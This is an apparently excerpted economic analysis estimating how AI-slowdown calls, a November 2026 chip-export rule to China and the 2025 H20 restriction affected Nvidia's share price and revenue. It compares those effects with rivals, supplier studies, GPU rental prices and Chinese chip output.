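| 26 August | Nothing yet, as Nvidia's new forecast affected prices the next day | $5.05 trillion |
| 27 August | Nvidia forecast about 70% sales growth for the following fiscal year | $5.49 trillion |
| 4 September | Shares had kept rising | $5.55 trillion |
| 11 September | Last close before Amodei's essay | $5.26 trillion |
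| 14 September | First trading day after the essay | $5.08 trillion |
| 6 October | Record share price during the day's trading | $5.86 trillion |

Nvidia's shares fell 8.32% in the five trading days to 14 September, including about 5.1% in the first four days, before the essay. Some investors may have worried early, because the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned that week with a public warning about AI. Others may have been taking profits after the August rise. An event study that started a week earlier would include any early worry about regulation, but also the effects of everything else that happened that week.

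Nvidia's market value rose by 8.74%, or $441.5 billion, on 27 August, two and a half times the loss on 14 September. Investors had expected sales to grow by 45% the next year, according to 金融界's *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录* (2026). A forecast of 70% growth raised that year's expected sales by 17% (170 ÷ 145 ≈ 1.17). The forecast was based on Nvidia's own order book, whereas the AI laboratories' leaders had only said that they wanted to slow down.

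OpenAI paused frontier training for two weeks that August. Yicai reported the pause on the 19th, while Nvidia's shares were in the middle of seven straight daily falls. But the falls seem to have begun several days earlier, and investors were also nervous about Nvidia's coming results. The pause may have contributed, but nobody could measure its effect from those prices.

Nvidia's shares rose about 15% between 14 September and early October. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026), a Bloomberg article, credited the sales forecast and the largest share buyback in history, worth $150 billion, or about 3% of Nvidia's value in mid-September. The recovery suggests that most investors did not expect a binding slowdown soon, but the shares might have risen even more without the calls.

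A second round of warnings hardly moved the market. On 29 September, Reuters reported that a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus described advanced AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence, and OpenAI reportedly shelved a new model over safety concerns. The Nasdaq fell only 0.09% (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower amid AI safety concerns, poor economic data* (2026)). Investors may have already heard most of this two weeks earlier. The same day, the leading companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, which puts no limits on chips.

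### The November export rule

On 16 November the Commerce Department filed its rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. Unlike the September calls, it was binding. But Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive four days earlier, and the company was about to publish its quarterly results, so either could also have affected its share price. The table assumes a beta of 1.7 for every day.

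| Date | News | Nvidia | Nasdaq | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Huang resigned | −4.34% | −0.39% | −3.7 points |
| 13 November | The bank HSBC more than halved its price target for Nvidia | About −2% | −0.91% | About −0.5 points |
| 16 November | Commerce filed the rule | −4.12% | −2.5% | +0.1 points |
| 17 November | Investors awaited results, due after the close | −0.44% | −0.74% | +0.8 points |

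Nvidia's shares fell more than 4% on 16 November, but the wider market decline can explain nearly all of that without the rule, since the Nasdaq fell 2.5% and Nvidia had a beta of 1.7. Intel, Micron, Marvell and Arm each lost more than 6%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) attributed the falls to a wider sell-off in AI shares and did not mention the rule.

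Many investors may not have known about the rule before the market closed that day. Combs (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, reported it at about 10 p.m. New York time, so 17 November is the better date to test. Based on the prices in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), Nvidia again did slightly better than expected given the market's fall.

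A longer window gives a very different result. Nvidia lost about another 19% between the closes on 17 and 20 November. The rule took effect on the 19th, but investors were also weighing the quarterly results and did not know who would run the company. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) mainly blamed the leadership upheaval.

Nvidia's results were strong, but some investors may have sold shares because of its forecast. secwatch.observer notes that the forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter covers an extra week. Total revenue would rise 12% from the previous quarter, but revenue per week would rise only about 4%. Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%.

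Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's CEO on 23 November, and the company's shares rose 31.05% to $164.50 (24/7 Wall St., *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23*, 2026). Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in value, according to *Nvidia stock surges 31% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (Hilotin, 2026).

That rise also suggests that the export rule did not cause most of the earlier fall. Nvidia closed at about $163 on 13 November, the last trading day before Commerce filed the rule. Ten days later, with the rule in force and Huang back, the price was about 1% higher. Huang's return should not have reversed a fall caused mainly by the rule.

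The rule therefore seems to have had little effect on Nvidia's value, though there are other possible explanations. Lawyers called the rule long-awaited, so investors may have priced it in months earlier, and an event study measures only the effect of unexpected news. Investors may also have expected gentler enforcement once Huang was back, since President Trump claimed credit for his return. Nvidia's share price had also been unusually unstable already. The day before the resignation, it was about 29% below its October record. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) points out that this makes the causes harder to separate.

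### Using rivals' shares to separate the causes

A rule that restricts all AI chips should hurt AMD and Broadcom as well as Nvidia, whereas trouble at Nvidia alone should help them because its customers may switch. All three fell on 14 September. On 12 November, when Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO, Nvidia fell while AMD rose 5.86% and Broadcom 5.54%. In Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026), Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, said that "the demand for the chips is not going down" and that people would buy other companies' chips if Nvidia's were no longer the best.

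This comparison worked for only a day. On 13 November AMD fell 8.75%, more than erasing its gain. Thomas Hayes, an investor at Great Hill Capital, said in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026) that Nvidia's financing and guarantees for its customers "are now over". If so, Nvidia's problem would spread to the whole industry, because some of those customers could no longer pay for new data centres. Rivals' share prices can still help to identify the cause of a fall, but they are less useful when one company sells most of the chips and also lends its customers money.

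### What the April 2025 restriction cost Nvidia

The best-documented case of an actual rule is the licence requirement for the H20. Nvidia disclosed it after the market closed on 15 April 2025, and the next day its shares fell about 6.9% while the Nasdaq fell about 3.1%. With the same assumed beta, the abnormal return is about −1.6 points, or roughly $45 billion of market value. That is smaller than the September 2026 figure, even though the September calls were only a proposal. One explanation is that a slowdown in AI development would threaten sales everywhere, while the licence requirement affected one product in one country. The estimate is rough because there was also heavy trading on tariff news that month.

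Investors learned of the export restriction in April. Six weeks later, Nvidia reported what it had cost, along with strong results, and its shares rose more than 4% in after-hours trading (CRN Asia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang decries US export curbs*). The $4.5 billion charge was smaller than Nvidia had originally warned. An event study dated to that report would therefore misleadingly suggest that the restriction helped the company.

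NVIDIA could not deliver $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter. The $8 billion is twice the amount by which H20 revenue actually fell from one quarter to the next, because it is measured against what NVIDIA had hoped to sell rather than against the previous quarter's sales.

Nvidia's managers said in the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that the government had given no grace period for selling existing inventory. A few months' notice would have reduced the write-off.

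### Nvidia's sales with and without China

Nvidia's annual report gives China's share of its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, in a table reproduced by edgar.tools' *Segment Information*.

| Fiscal year ending | China, including Hong Kong | All countries | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20.2% |
| January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19.2% |
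| January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9.1% |

Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers fell by 21% in the year to January 2026, when the H20 restriction took effect, while its revenue from everyone else rose by 86%. That year includes $4.6 billion of H20s sold before the restriction, so the drop afterwards was steeper than 21%.

Nvidia changed how it assigned revenue by location in the middle of that year, so these figures are easy to misread. It had previously used the place where it shipped its products, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). On that basis, China accounted for $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025 (Bullfincher). The increase to $19.7 billion under the new method does not show that sales to China rose after the restriction. The new method also counts chips that a Chinese company bought for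 a data centre in Malaysia, for example, so it does not measure how many chips entered China.

Quarterly revenue kept growing, from $44.1 billion in the quarter of the restriction to $57.0 billion six months later and $68.1 billion in the quarter to January 2026. Over the next three quarters it rose to $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and, in the quarter to October 2026, $115.8 billion.

Nvidia could grow and still lose revenue to the controls. If its revenue from China had grown as fast as its revenue from other countries, it would have earned $46.6 billion there in the year to January 2026, about $27 billion more than it did.

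The true loss was probably smaller. While chips were scarce, Nvidia could sell some of that capacity to other customers, and China's pressure on companies to buy domestic chips would have reduced sales anyway. But the loss could also have been larger, since Chinese AI companies were expanding quickly and might have bought more than customers elsewhere. A loss of between a few billion dollars and $27 billion seems reasonable for that year, but Nvidia's accounts aren't enough to narrow it further.

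### Suppliers with fewer other customers

Nvidia is unusual because so many other customers were waiting for its products. The best evidence on ordinary suppliers comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva. The report examines what happened to American companies when the US government restricted exports to their Chinese customers. It identifies these companies from records of who supplies whom and compares them with similar companies whose customers were not restricted.

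The affected suppliers' shares had abnormal returns of about −2.5% around the announcements, which took some $130 billion off their combined value. Their profits, employment and bank credit also fell. Many also stopped selling to other Chinese companies, including ones the government had not restricted. Crosignani and colleagues found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

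The study is much more reliable than any single day's move in Nvidia's share price because it combines many announcements. Oil prices or a resignation may distort the result for one date, but they are unlikely to distort dozens in the same direction. The comparison with similar companies also removes most industry-wide effects.

The results may not apply to AI chips in 2026, because most of the restrictions came before the current shortage, when a supplier that lost a Chinese customer could not easily sell the same goods to someone else. The results are probably a better guide to a small maker of specialised equipment or software than to Nvidia. A government that uses Nvidia's growth to argue that controls are harmless may overlook the companies they hurt most.

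### Rents, Chinese chips and blocked data centres

Rental prices are another kind of evidence because they depend on how many chips people can actually use. In September 2024, almost two years after the US restricted sales of Nvidia's A100 to China, the Financial Times reported that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while similar American companies charged about $10.

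Scarcity should have made the Chinese price higher, so the low price suggests that smuggled chips, or chips bought before the ban, were meeting small customers' demand. Lower electricity and labour costs could also explain part of the difference. The price is weaker evidence about frontier training, because the A100 was already an old chip and a few small providers could not offer tens of thousands of them in one cluster.

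Estimates of Chinese chip production vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main Ascend model in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Even 600,000 would equal only 3% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, most of which are faster.

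Any rise in Huawei's output is only partly due to the controls, because China was subsidising its chip industry before they began. BIS and Huawei both have reasons to choose convenient numbers, since BIS wants to show that its controls work and Huawei wants customers to believe that it can deliver. Independent counts of finished chips, and of the foreign memory inside them, would be more useful than either side's announcements.

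The research project Data Center Watch found that local opposition helped to block $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delay another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. These figures include land and buildings, so they overstate the value of the chips involved. Developers may also have moved some projects to other sites. Nvidia's annual revenue more than doubled in the fiscal year that covers most of that period, so the blocked projects evidently did not leave it short of customers.
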